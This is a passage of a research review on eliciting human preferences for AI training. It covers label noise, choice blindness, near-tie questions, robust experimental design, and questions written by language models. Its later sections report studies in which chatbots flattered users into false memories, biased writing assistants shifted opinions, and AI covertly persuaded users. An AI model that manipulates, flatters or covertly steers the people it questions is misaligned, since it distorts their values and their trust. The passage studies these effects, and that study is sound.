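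The headline figure seems to add together two counts from the appendix: 17 verdicts that flipped when the panels included only consistent raters, and 11 that flipped when they included only inconsistent ones. If so, keeping only the consistent raters flipped about 11 percent of verdicts. A larger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. A theme can contain both mild and appalling requests, and a careful rater who tells them apart will look less consistent than one who condemns them all. That could help explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The finding shows that a verdict depends on whose ratings count, which is important, but it isn't evidence of noise or of a query changing anyone's answer.

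### Defending a choice one didn't make

Telling people that they gave an answer they didn't give is a much stronger disturbance. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

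Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this method on the kind of task that companies use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better AI reply in 20 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen reply and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

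Participants didn't object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91 percent. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. One participant had picked a reply explaining that people associated Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the sky after the sun and the moon. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

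Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the reply they had chosen, so anyone who noticed but said nothing counted as blind. Twenty participants showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards, and nine of them had been counted as missing all four. Others gave reasons that matched the reply they had originally picked, even though the screen showed the other one, so they may have been answering from memory without looking closely.

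The swaps undermine the use of explanations as a check on people's preferences. If someone can justify either reply with equal ease, a sensible justification is weak evidence that she had a preference at all. The 91 percent is not an error rate for training data, though, because annotation companies don't swap people's choices, and the participants here had already clicked on their real choice before the swap. Wu studied the effect of wrong labels separately, by corrupting them on purpose.

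Many of Wu's participants probably had only weak preferences. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some pairs of replies were also very similar, because the two replies only had to differ by about a tenth of their characters. People notice more reversals when they care more about the subject. In an earlier experiment with statements about moral issues, participants noticed between a third and half of the reversals as they happened.

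The swaps led participants to defend a reply they had rejected. Wu didn't ask them to choose again later, so the experiment can't show whether they had come to prefer it.

### Effects that outlast the answer

Wu cites a follow-up to the face experiments in which other researchers asked people to choose again, and the false feedback influenced their later choices. In another experiment, participants' voting intentions shifted after researchers secretly reversed some of their answers to a political survey. Perhaps people work out what they like partly from what they think they chose.

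These two results are the best evidence that a query can cause a value shift, although Wu doesn't say how long either effect lasted. Both also depend on deception. An honest question doesn't tell people anything false about themselves, so the results mainly show what could happen when a learner misreports someone's answers, which it might do by accident. Suppose the kidney learner summarizes its posterior by telling the committee member, "You care more about life expectancy than about dependents." If the posterior is wrong, she has received much the same false feedback as the people who got the wrong photograph.

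Honest questions can have lasting effects too. Asking people whether they intend to vote or give blood can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. Meta-analyses have generally found a small average effect. A change in behavior doesn't have to mean a change in values, since someone who always thought giving blood was worthwhile may only have needed a reminder. The research also deals mostly with questions about a person's own future actions, often ones that most people approve of. Choosing between two hypothetical kidney patients doesn't commit anyone to doing anything, so it is hard to say whether the effect would carry over.

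### When answers hold steady

People's answers are still informative. In the second kidney study, stability averaged 93 percent across the six repeated pairs. For *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from that line of surveys, and the models correctly predicted about 90 percent of the same person's other choices. Some of those choices were probably repeats of pairs the model had already seen, which would make them easier to predict. Even so, the models could not have been this accurate if people were mostly guessing.

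Many framings have little effect on people's answers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous by researchers who tested five framings on moral philosophers, reports that only the one modeled on the disease problem clearly changed their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a large effect, but if the wording pushed people in only one direction, 53 percent of the philosophers in their study would have given the same answer either way.

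Answers tend to be stable when one option is clearly better by the person's own standards, as with the easy kidney pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues name three further conditions: people agree on what they are judging, they already have a view about it, and the way of asking doesn't distort that view. They expect many ordinary labeling tasks to meet these conditions, such as choosing between a good reply and an obviously bad one. Questions about contested values meet them less often. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews, for instance, six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

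How stable people's answers need to be depends on what the answers are for. Boerstler and colleagues think it might not matter much if someone wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. But they argue that nobody should base a policy for deciding who gets a kidney on a survey that didn't check whether people's answers change over time.

Checking answers for noise is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. But if the repeated items keep their original wording, people swayed by that wording will be swayed the same way again, and their answers will look stable. More thorough checks, which can also detect sensitivity to wording, would add 15 to 25 percent to the cost.

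## Are the most informative questions also the easiest to sway?

Some of the most informative questions are also the easiest to sway. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer reveals most about a reward gap when the gap is close to zero, which is also when a small push is most likely to change the answer. But a question whose answer the learner can't predict may still be easy for the person, and a good method looks for such questions. How well it finds them depends on its model of the person.

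### Why close choices are easy to move

Suppose the screen layout makes patient A look slightly better, as if it added 0.5 points to A's reward. If the woman on the kidney committee values both patients equally, the layout raises her chance of picking A from 50 to 62 percent. If she already values A 3 points more than B, it raises her chance only from 95 to 97 percent, about one-seventh as much.

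The most informative questions are also the easiest to sway because a push has the same effect on the probability of an answer as a real change in the reward gap, and an answer is informative when its probability depends strongly on that gap. A small push changes the probability p of an answer by about p(1 − p) times the size of the push, and p(1 − p) is also the Fisher information about the gap.

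A push that changes more answers doesn't always do more damage, though. If the same push came with every repetition of a question, the learner would overestimate the gap by 0.5 points whether the true gap was 0 or 3. If the true gap was 3, it would still rank the patients correctly. But if she preferred B by less than 0.5 points, it would conclude that she preferred A.

The same thing happens when the learner has two hypotheses about her that predict opposite answers. On a clean-split question, she gives the answer that fits the true hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and a push of 0.5 against it lowers that to about 85 percent, so most of her answers still favor the true hypothesis. On a closer pair, where she would give the fitting answer 60 percent of the time, the same push lowers that to 48 percent. Most of her answers then favor the wrong hypothesis, and the learner grows more confident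 in it as it collects more answers.

When people clearly prefer one option, a weak influence barely changes their choice, but a strong one can. The wording change that swayed the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had an effect of about 2.1 points, enough to lower the chance of choosing an option from 95 percent to 71 percent.

### Which methods ask about near-ties

Volume removal and entropy sampling both favor pairs whose outcome the learner can't predict. Market researchers use a similar rule, called utility balance, in conjoint analysis, a survey technique for estimating how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. The rule pairs products that score about the same on the current estimates. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that applying it adaptively makes minor features look too important relative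 to major ones and makes the questions more likely to be inefficient. In one set of real survey data, people's errors on these adaptive questions were at least as large as on questions fixed in advance.

Information gain, which *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes as standard for preference learning, treats near-ties differently. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues demonstrate this in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) by optimizing the two halves of the information gain formula separately. They assume that a person has an ideal, such as a favorite shade of blue, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If she is choosing between two shades, the learner is least able to predict her answer when they lie equally far from its best guess of her favorite, on opposite sides. She finds the question easiest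 when her favorite is clearly closer to one of them. So the learner spreads the two shades apart along the direction in which it is most uncertain about her favorite. If its best guess is exactly right, she will like both shades equally, but if her favorite is closer to one of them, she can answer with some confidence.

The right distance between the shades depends on how the learner models people's mistakes. In this invented example, the person's favorite is one unit from the learner's guess, and the settings make the two models agree in the middle row.

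| Distance of each shade from the learner's guess | Picks the closer shade, constant noise | Picks the closer shade, Nadagouda and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 73% |

A learner that makes the usual assumption of constant noise would choose the most distant shades available. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also struggle to compare options that have little in common, so their model favors a moderate distance. If they are right, a learner that assumes constant noise will expect a near-certain answer to the most distant pair, but the answer will be correct only 73 percent of the time. A push of 0.5 could lower that to about 63 percent, even though the learner had treated the question as almost impossible to sway.

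The protection also weakens late in the questioning, when information gain starts to favor near-ties too.

### Do undecided people follow a push more readily?

The arithmetic assumes a push is worth the same number of points on every question. But people might ignore pushes when they know what they want, or resist them on choices they care about. Several scholars have claimed that how a choice is presented is unlikely to affect people with clear preferences, according to *Nudgeability*, a review of research on nudges (small changes in presentation meant to influence a choice).

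*When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* (Venema, Kroese and colleagues, 2020) tested whether nudges work best on people without a clear preference. In the first experiment, 255 people recruited online sorted colors into green and blue. For seven ambiguous colors, one group saw a bar that supposedly showed that 62 to 82 percent of earlier participants had chosen green. Another group saw a bar favoring blue, and a control group saw no bar.

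Only about half of the people who were shown a bar noticed it. Those who noticed a green bar called the ambiguous colors green 74 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent in the control group. For those who noticed a blue bar, the figure was 63 percent, which wasn't significantly different from the control group, though the blue bar should have lowered it. When the researchers included everyone who had missed the bar, the differences between the three groups weren't significant. They suspect that the colors looked slightly green to begin with, so the bar worked only when it confirmed what people were already inclined to say. The experiment couldn't compare ambiguous colors with clear ones, because the bars for clear colors always favored the correct answer.

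In the second experiment, 97 people who ate meat selected or rejected products in a simulated online shop. In the second half, they also saw a bar indicating that 82 percent of earlier participants had rejected each meat product. On average, people selected 31 percent of the meat products without the bar and 28 percent with it, which was not a significant difference. But the bar had a stronger effect on people who had said beforehand that they felt conflicted about eating meat. Since everyone saw the bar in the second half, some of the change could have happened anyway.

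This modestly supports the near-tie argument, but the conflict over meat resembles the choices a preference learner tends to pick. Someone weighing many dependents against many years of life is more likely to feel torn than indifferent.

### What happens when the close answers are wrong

Wu tested how wrong answers affect a reward model, using 160,800 pairs of AI replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Wu swapped the labels on some pairs, so that the reply people had rejected was marked as the one they preferred. In a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 10 percent of the labels at random lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected replies was more sensitive, and halved when about 16 percent of the labels were swapped. In a model with two billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33 percent.

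Wu then swapped 30 percent of the labels, chosen by the size of the reward gap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what both models learned, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The table shows how often the smaller model's preferred reply differed from that of a model trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Preferences reversed on new pairs |
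|---|---|
| 30%, clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Corrupting the closest pairs therefore did about twice as much harm as corrupting the same number of random pairs, and almost as much as making half of all the labels wrong. Developers might not notice such damage. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt. When half of the labels had been swapped at random, the model's picks were no better than replies chosen at random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

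The experiment shows that the labels on close pairs strongly affect the reward model, but it is weaker evidence that those labels are easy to sway. If people had been indifferent between the two replies, their labels would have split about evenly, and swapping them all would have kept the split about even. The labels must have contained real information, so people probably weren't indifferent to many of the pairs that the model scored as close. Wu also reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a push of 0.5 would change only about 12 in 100 answers when the two replies are exactly tied.

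Wu connects close pairs with manipulation by citing another result from the same study. When a researcher told AI judges that they had chosen the reply they actually rejected, some accepted this false claim more often if their original preference was weak. But these judges were language models, not people. Wu also classed a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, even though a judge can disagree confidently.

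### When people change, waver or break the model's rules

Keswani and colleagues tested active selection directly in their 2024 simulations of moral choices. They compared three ways of choosing pairs:

- Random selection ignores earlier answers.
- Version-space selection keeps track of the weights that fit the answers so far. It asks about the pair that the current best model scores as closest to a tie, which should rule out many of the remaining weights.
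- Bayesian selection asks the question with the highest information gain.

Each simulated person had 3 to 15 features to weigh and answered up to 50 questions. The learner fitted the same kind of weighted sum to the answers regardless of how it chose the questions. The researchers checked how well it predicted 1,000 new choices and averaged the results over 50 simulated people for each setup. When people had stable weights and made no errors, both active methods beat random selection every time.

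The researchers then had people change their weights once, after a set number of questions. In the four main versions, a person dropped every feature except her most important one, kept one feature chosen at random, went from one feature to many, or switched to an entirely new set of weights. The last version was meant to represent someone who adopts different moral principles.

With five features, Bayesian selection recovered well. When people narrowed to their most important feature after 10 questions, it overtook random selection within another 10. After a complete switch, it needed up to 20 more questions to do so. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random selection for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Complete switches were the hardest to recover from. When people kept their top four features and dropped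 the others, both active methods recovered and stayed ahead of random selection.

Other simulations modeled people whose decisions didn't fit a weighted sum. Some people used if-then rules, such as favoring patients over 50 regardless of their exact age. For these people, the active methods did about as well as random selection or worse when there were few features, while Bayesian selection was slightly ahead after 30 questions when there were many. Other people gave a feature more weight in combination with another, such as counting dependents more when the patient was young. Both active methods could still beat random selection if there were few such combinations. When people relied on features missing from the learner's data, every method's accuracy fell, and the advantage of active selection shrank as the number of missing features grew.

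The simulations with noise are the most relevant to near-ties. In one kind, response noise, the person calculates the reward gap correctly and then adds a random error, so she mostly makes mistakes on close pairs. When the noise was high, Bayesian selection still did better than random selection, but version-space selection no longer did. The near-tie argument implies this result, because version-space selection picks close pairs regardless of whether the person can answer them reliably.

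In the other kind, preference noise, the person draws slightly different weights for every question. Bayesian selection then did about as well as random selection at almost every level of noise. This is probably because the learner expects people to answer more reliably when the patients differ more. But when the weights vary, doubling the differences between two patients doubles both the reward gap and the error, so the answer is no more reliable.

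| What the simulated people did | Result against random selection |
|---|---|
| Kept the same weights and made no errors | Both active methods won |
| Made errors mainly on close pairs | Bayesian won, version-space tied at high noise |
| Drew new weights for each question | Usually a tie |
| Changed weights early, with five features | Bayesian won after a short delay |
| Changed completely and late, with 10 features | Tie or loss |
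| Used if-then rules, with few features | Tie or loss |
| Used many features the learner couldn't see | Close to a tie |

Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study suggests that several of these problems occur together in real people. Their answers vary most on close pairs, as with response noise, and their weights also seem to change between sessions. Keswani and colleagues didn't simulate both of these together with a misspecified model, so the table may understate the difficulty.

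The simulations can't show whether active selection causes preferences to change, because each simulated person's preferences changed at a fixed point in the session, whichever questions the learner asked. If difficult questions make people reconsider, active selection would also cause more of the changes it handles badly.

### Why early mistakes last

When a person's preferences change, every learner is left with outdated answers. A learner that actively selects its questions has a second problem, because it has used those answers to choose what to ask.

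Suppose the committee member's first two answers to clean-split questions both favor dependents-first, so the learner assigns that weighting a probability of about 99 percent. She then decides that dependents shouldn't count for much. Another question like the first two would probably reveal the change, but the learner calculates an expected gain of only 0.03 bits from it and asks about something else. Random selection doesn't depend on the learner's probabilities, so it will eventually return to dependents.

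An early answer can also cause this problem without being outdated, if it was a slip or the result of pressure. Researchers have studied the effect in computerized adaptive tests, which give a student harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* cites research showing that early misses lead to severe underestimates of ability. A strong student who misreads the first two questions then has to answer easier ones correctly before the test returns to their level.

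One remedy is to include the chance of a careless mistake in the model. In the usual model, a student whose ability is 5 points above a question's difficulty has a 0.7 percent chance of getting it wrong. An average student whose ability matches the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, so a wrong answer is 75 times as likely from the average student. If the model includes a 2 percent chance that any student slips up, that ratio falls to about 19. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* describes simulations in which this kind of model, combined with a less confident starting assumption, reduced the errors in estimating the ability of strong students who had missed the first two questions. The test returned to harder questions sooner.

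Hauser and Toubia's criticism of utility balance started a debate about whether adaptive selection itself causes bias. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that it needn't, at least for a Bayesian learner. The choice of question depends on earlier answers, which the learner has already taken into account, so that choice adds no evidence for or against any hypothesis. This holds however the learner picks its questions, provided its model of the answers is correct. If a push has changed an answer and the model doesn't allow for pushes, the learner gives that answer the wrong weight and then uses the mistaken result to choose its next question.

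### Designs that expect the model to be wrong

Robust experimental design aims to choose questions that remain useful when the learner's model is inaccurate. Two recent methods make the learner give each answer less weight.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses how to select experiments, and an imaginary adversary then distorts the relationship between the unknown weights and the answers so that the learner finds out as little as possible. The distorted relationship can differ from the learner's model only by a limited amount. The learner picks the experiments that give the most information in the worst case.

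The researchers prove that the best response to such an adversary is to raise the probability of each answer to a power α, between 0 and 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × (chance of the answer)^α

At α = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and at α = 0 the learner ignores the answer. The committee member's choice of patient B raised the probability of life-years-first from 50 to 77 percent. With α = 0.5, the probability would have risen only to 65 percent.

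The method also changes how the learner scores questions. Here are the scores for two equally likely hypotheses that predict opposite answers.

| Question | Information gain | Robust score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean split (90/10) | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Near-tie (60/40) | 0.029 bits | 0.015 bits |

The clean split keeps 61 percent of its score and the near-tie keeps half, so the robust score favors clean splits over near-ties slightly more than the original score does. A near-tie may still score highest if no better question is available.

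Abdulsamad and colleagues tried their method on a simulated trial in which 100 people each test one of two versions of something, and the results vary more than the model predicts. The average error was 0.106 with ordinary Bayesian design. It fell to 0.071 at α = 0.147, but rose to 0.120 at α = 0.011, where the learner had become too cautious. The method therefore depends on a good choice of α, and the researchers say nobody yet knows how to adjust it as data come in. At the best setting they tested, the method assigned all 100 people to the same version and left the learner to rely on its prior for the other. A robust design can thus avoid a topic entirely. The method also plans each experiment without considering later ones.

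Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the probability of the answer with a loss, a penalty for how badly a hypothesis fits the data:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−ω × loss)

The learning rate, ω, sets how much influence the data have. With a suitable loss, surprising observations count for less, which protects the learner from outliers such as faulty sensor readings. The learner uses the same loss to score possible experiments, so surprising results also count for less when it chooses among them. The researchers call this score the Gibbs expected information gain.

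In one test, the learner had to find two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. When some of the readings were corrupted, it located the objects better with this score than with ordinary information gain. In another test, it had to learn a simulated person's preferences from 10 choices between pairs of baskets of goods. The loss that worked best against outliers couldn't be used for this task because it needs a smooth model. A simpler loss, which raises the probability of each answer to a power, had low error whether the model was right or wrong.

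This protection also has drawbacks. In a simulated drug trial where the model was correct, the learner fell behind ordinary Bayesian design because it learned too slowly. When the model was wrong, the learner's predictions under the simpler loss got worse as it collected more data, probably because the learning rate was unsuitable. Designers must choose the learning rate before collecting any data, and the calculations were so demanding that Barlas and colleagues tested only one rate in the search for hidden objects.

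Both methods guard against a wrong model of how answers arise, but neither models a person whose values change in response to a question. The adversary in the maximin method can make the likely weights differ from one experiment to the next, but Abdulsamad and colleagues interpret this as a mistake in the learner's starting beliefs. The learner still scores well for discovering the weights a person has after a question, even if the question changed them.

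Caution could even increase the learner's influence on the person. At α = 0.5, each answer counts for half as much, so the learner needs twice as many answers to become equally confident. If every question has some chance of changing her mind, asking twice as many makes a change more likely.

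## What changes when a language model writes the questions?

In most of the experiments so far, a designer listed the features in advance and the learner filled in a template. A language model can decide what to ask about and how to word the question. It can therefore ask about things nobody thought to list, but the wording becomes part of the query and can push people toward an answer.

### How the model finds a question

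The simplest method is to ask a language model for a good question. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this Generative Active Task Elicitation, or GATE. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people for five minutes, using invented examples, yes-or-no questions or open questions. Each of the 388 participants had one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, what counts as a valid email address, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted from the transcript how each person would judge new cases.

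For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 made better predictions from its yes-or-no interviews than from these paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to confirm the difference for the bread question. People don't always describe their preferences well. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

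GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how informative the answers would be. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added a Bayesian learner to do that calculation. In its system, OPEN, the language model lists 10 features a reader might care about, such as whether an article discusses science. The learner picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and the language model turns it into an ordinary question with example articles. About 40 people tested each version. OPEN predicted their choices between newspaper articles better than versions in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons or made the predictions. Asking ordinary questions also helped, since predictions got worse when people had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves.

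Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did away with the fixed list of features. A hypothesis can be any piece of text, such as a paragraph about someone's taste in films. Before each question, the learner goes through four steps:

1. It asks the language model for a varied set of hypotheses and discards any that don't fit the earlier answers.
2. It asks the model for several multiple-choice questions.
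3. For each question and each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely each answer would be if the hypothesis were true.
4. The learner calculates the information gain from these estimates and asks the question with the highest score.

The researchers illustrate this with a game of 20 Questions in which the learner already knows that the answer is a famous man born in the twentieth century.

| Candidate question | Learner's uncertainty | Uncertainty if it knew who he was | Gain in bits |
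|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the nineteenth century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal is another coin flip.

Across several language models and three sets of things to guess, this method raised the win rate by 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the same model for its next question. When GPT-4o had to guess animals, its success rate rose from 45 to 93 percent. The rate was only 70 percent when GPT-4o used its own judgment to choose among the candidate questions, and 25 percent when the learner skipped the check against earlier answers. Language models can make suggestions that contradict earlier answers. For example, a smaller model still suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the target was male.

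The method also improved film recommendations, though by less, after five questions to each of 200 simulated users. In every test, a language model answered in place of a person. The researchers sometimes used one model to ask and another to answer, which is a sensible way to imitate a mismatch between asker and answerer, but both models could differ from a real person in the same way.

An informative question may also be too hard to answer. In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024), a language model goes through the top-scoring comparisons and picks the first one it thinks the person can answer. *MAPLE* tested this with simulated drivers choosing routes, who couldn't answer when two routes were too similar on the features they cared about most. The drivers could answer 64 percent of all possible comparisons, but only 43 percent of those that ordinary active selection picked. Screening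 raised that to 58 percent. Screening therefore reduces the tendency to pick near-ties, but it depends on how well the model can tell which comparisons people can answer. One small model was so bad at this that screening with it would have made matters worse.

Interviews by language models have since become longer. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model asks ten open questions, then three to five follow-ups that quote the participant's words and probe unclear, inconsistent or emotional points. It then summarizes the person. The paper concludes that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. A model might learn that the woman on the kidney committee is compassionate and still not know which patient she would choose.

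### One question, two wordings

A language model could put the committee member's original choice to her in many ways. Here is a fairly neutral version:

> One kidney is available. Patient A has waited five years, has one dependent and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B has waited three years, has no dependents and would gain 20 years of life. Which patient should get the kidney, or do you have no preference?

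And here is a leading version:

> You've given such thoughtful answers. Since what really matters to you is saving years of life, wouldn't it be a waste to give this kidney to Patient A, who would gain only 10 years, when Patient B could have 20?

The leading version presupposes that she cares most about years of life, so if she disagrees, she has to correct the learner as well as choose a patient. It supplies a reason, avoiding waste, that she may never have thought of. The flattery makes disagreeing feel a little rude, and "only" makes 10 years sound trivial. It also leaves out the waiting times and the dependent, which are the reasons to choose A.

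This can happen without anyone intending it. If her earlier answers favored life-years, a model writing in a friendly, attentive tone could easily produce something similar. One participant who used the open-question chatbot in Handa and colleagues' study complained that it ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues attribute this to the model's prior assumptions about what users like.

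Summaries carry the same risk. If the learner tells her that she really means every kidney should do the most good, she may accept this because it is close enough to her own answer and better phrased. Other people may then misread her as well. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that using AI to write changes how readers see writers and their opinions.

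In the BED-LLM method, the language model predicts answers from the wording of the question, so a leading question can get a different score from a neutral one. Suppose the leading version adds 2 points to patient B's reward, about the same as the effect that rewording the disease problem had on philosophers. If the model predicts this correctly, the information gain falls from 0.15 to 0.10 bits, because the respondent is now likely to pick B under either candidate weighting.

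But leading wording can also raise the score. For the pair on which 99 percent of choices agreed, a 2-point push toward the unpopular patient raises the information gain from 0.03 to 0.13 bits, because the answer becomes harder to predict. Information gain therefore doesn't consistently favor fair wording. A push that the model fails to predict doesn't affect the score.

### What leading questions do to memory

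The most direct evidence on leading questions from chatbots concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers got out of their car, although they had arrived on foot.

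One group answered the questions in an online survey, and a second answered a chatbot that only read them out. A third group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the camera and the car, explained why they mattered and called the person's attention to detail "commendable". A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and repeated it a week later.

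| Questioning before the test | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and praised | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, averaged over the people in each group. The misleading questions alone doubled the rate. Putting them in a chat window added about 5 points, which could be chance, and the agreement and praise added almost 10 more. A week later, the people misled by the agreeing chatbot hadn't recovered, but the gap between them and the control group had shrunk from 26 points to 16 because the control group had started making more mistakes.

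The researchers wrote the falsehoods on purpose, and an honest learner wouldn't invent a detail like a getaway car. But a mistaken claim about someone's values is harder to correct than a false detail about a video, because there is no recording of the person's values to check.

False details can also take hold outside a police interview. According to *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a paper on trust in chatbots, a later experiment called *Slip through the chat* found that subtly inserting false information into chatbot conversations increased false memories.

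### Suggested words and changed opinions

When a writing assistant finishes people's sentences, the reasons it suggests can shift their opinions. In an experiment described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph favoring the same side as the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

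*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, people's attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position. Warning people beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

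These assistants were deliberately biased. The surveys also came soon after the writing, so it is hard to say how long the change lasted. Still, the result should worry anyone whose learner offers people ready-made reasons to choose from. If the committee member clicks on "because it would be a waste", she has adopted an argument the model wrote.

Models can also influence moral judgments through conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), researchers programmed two models with different moral outlooks. Each participant discussed moral dilemmas with one of the models and then gave their own verdicts. The paper reports that the models changed people's moral inclinations. The researchers also tested whether the effect carried over to views on public policy.

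A chatbot that teaches by asking questions had a much weaker effect. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a Socratic chatbot meant to help people spot real photographs with false captions. Among about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, the ability to tell true from false improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the advantage was gone a week later. The experiment measured a skill, not a value, but it shows that a conversation built around questions needn't have a lasting effect.

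### When the model is trying to persuade

Persuasion experiments give a rough idea of how much a model can change people's views when it tries. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for policies in text chats with participants, who then rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader shifted these ratings than a chat about an unrelated topic did.

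| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

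The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

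To test covert persuasion, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began arguing against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by 1 percentage point, which on its own is indistinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

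One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in that group never encountered the argument. But people who had more of these conversations weren't more persuaded. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A learner that asks about values chooses the subject and doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise it, so a smaller test in the same study is a closer comparison. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favorable view or a balanced one. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the open conversation about basic income, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A learner that unintentionally favored one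 side in an interview might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested that.

None of these figures measures the effect of sincere questions. The persuaders had a side to argue, and the researchers counted only movement toward that side. Questions that don't favor a side might lead one person to care more about dependents and another to care less, and the average would show no change even though both had changed their minds. A neutral kidney question also describes two patients without making an argument, so it lacks the many claims that seem to make AI persuasive.

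Sincere questions may also influence people in a way these experiments weren't designed to detect. The two people who changed their minds about dependents in the kidney interviews did so without hearing an argument. The 21-point shift therefore suggests how much deliberate persuasion can do in one conversation, but the effect of questions could exceed it.

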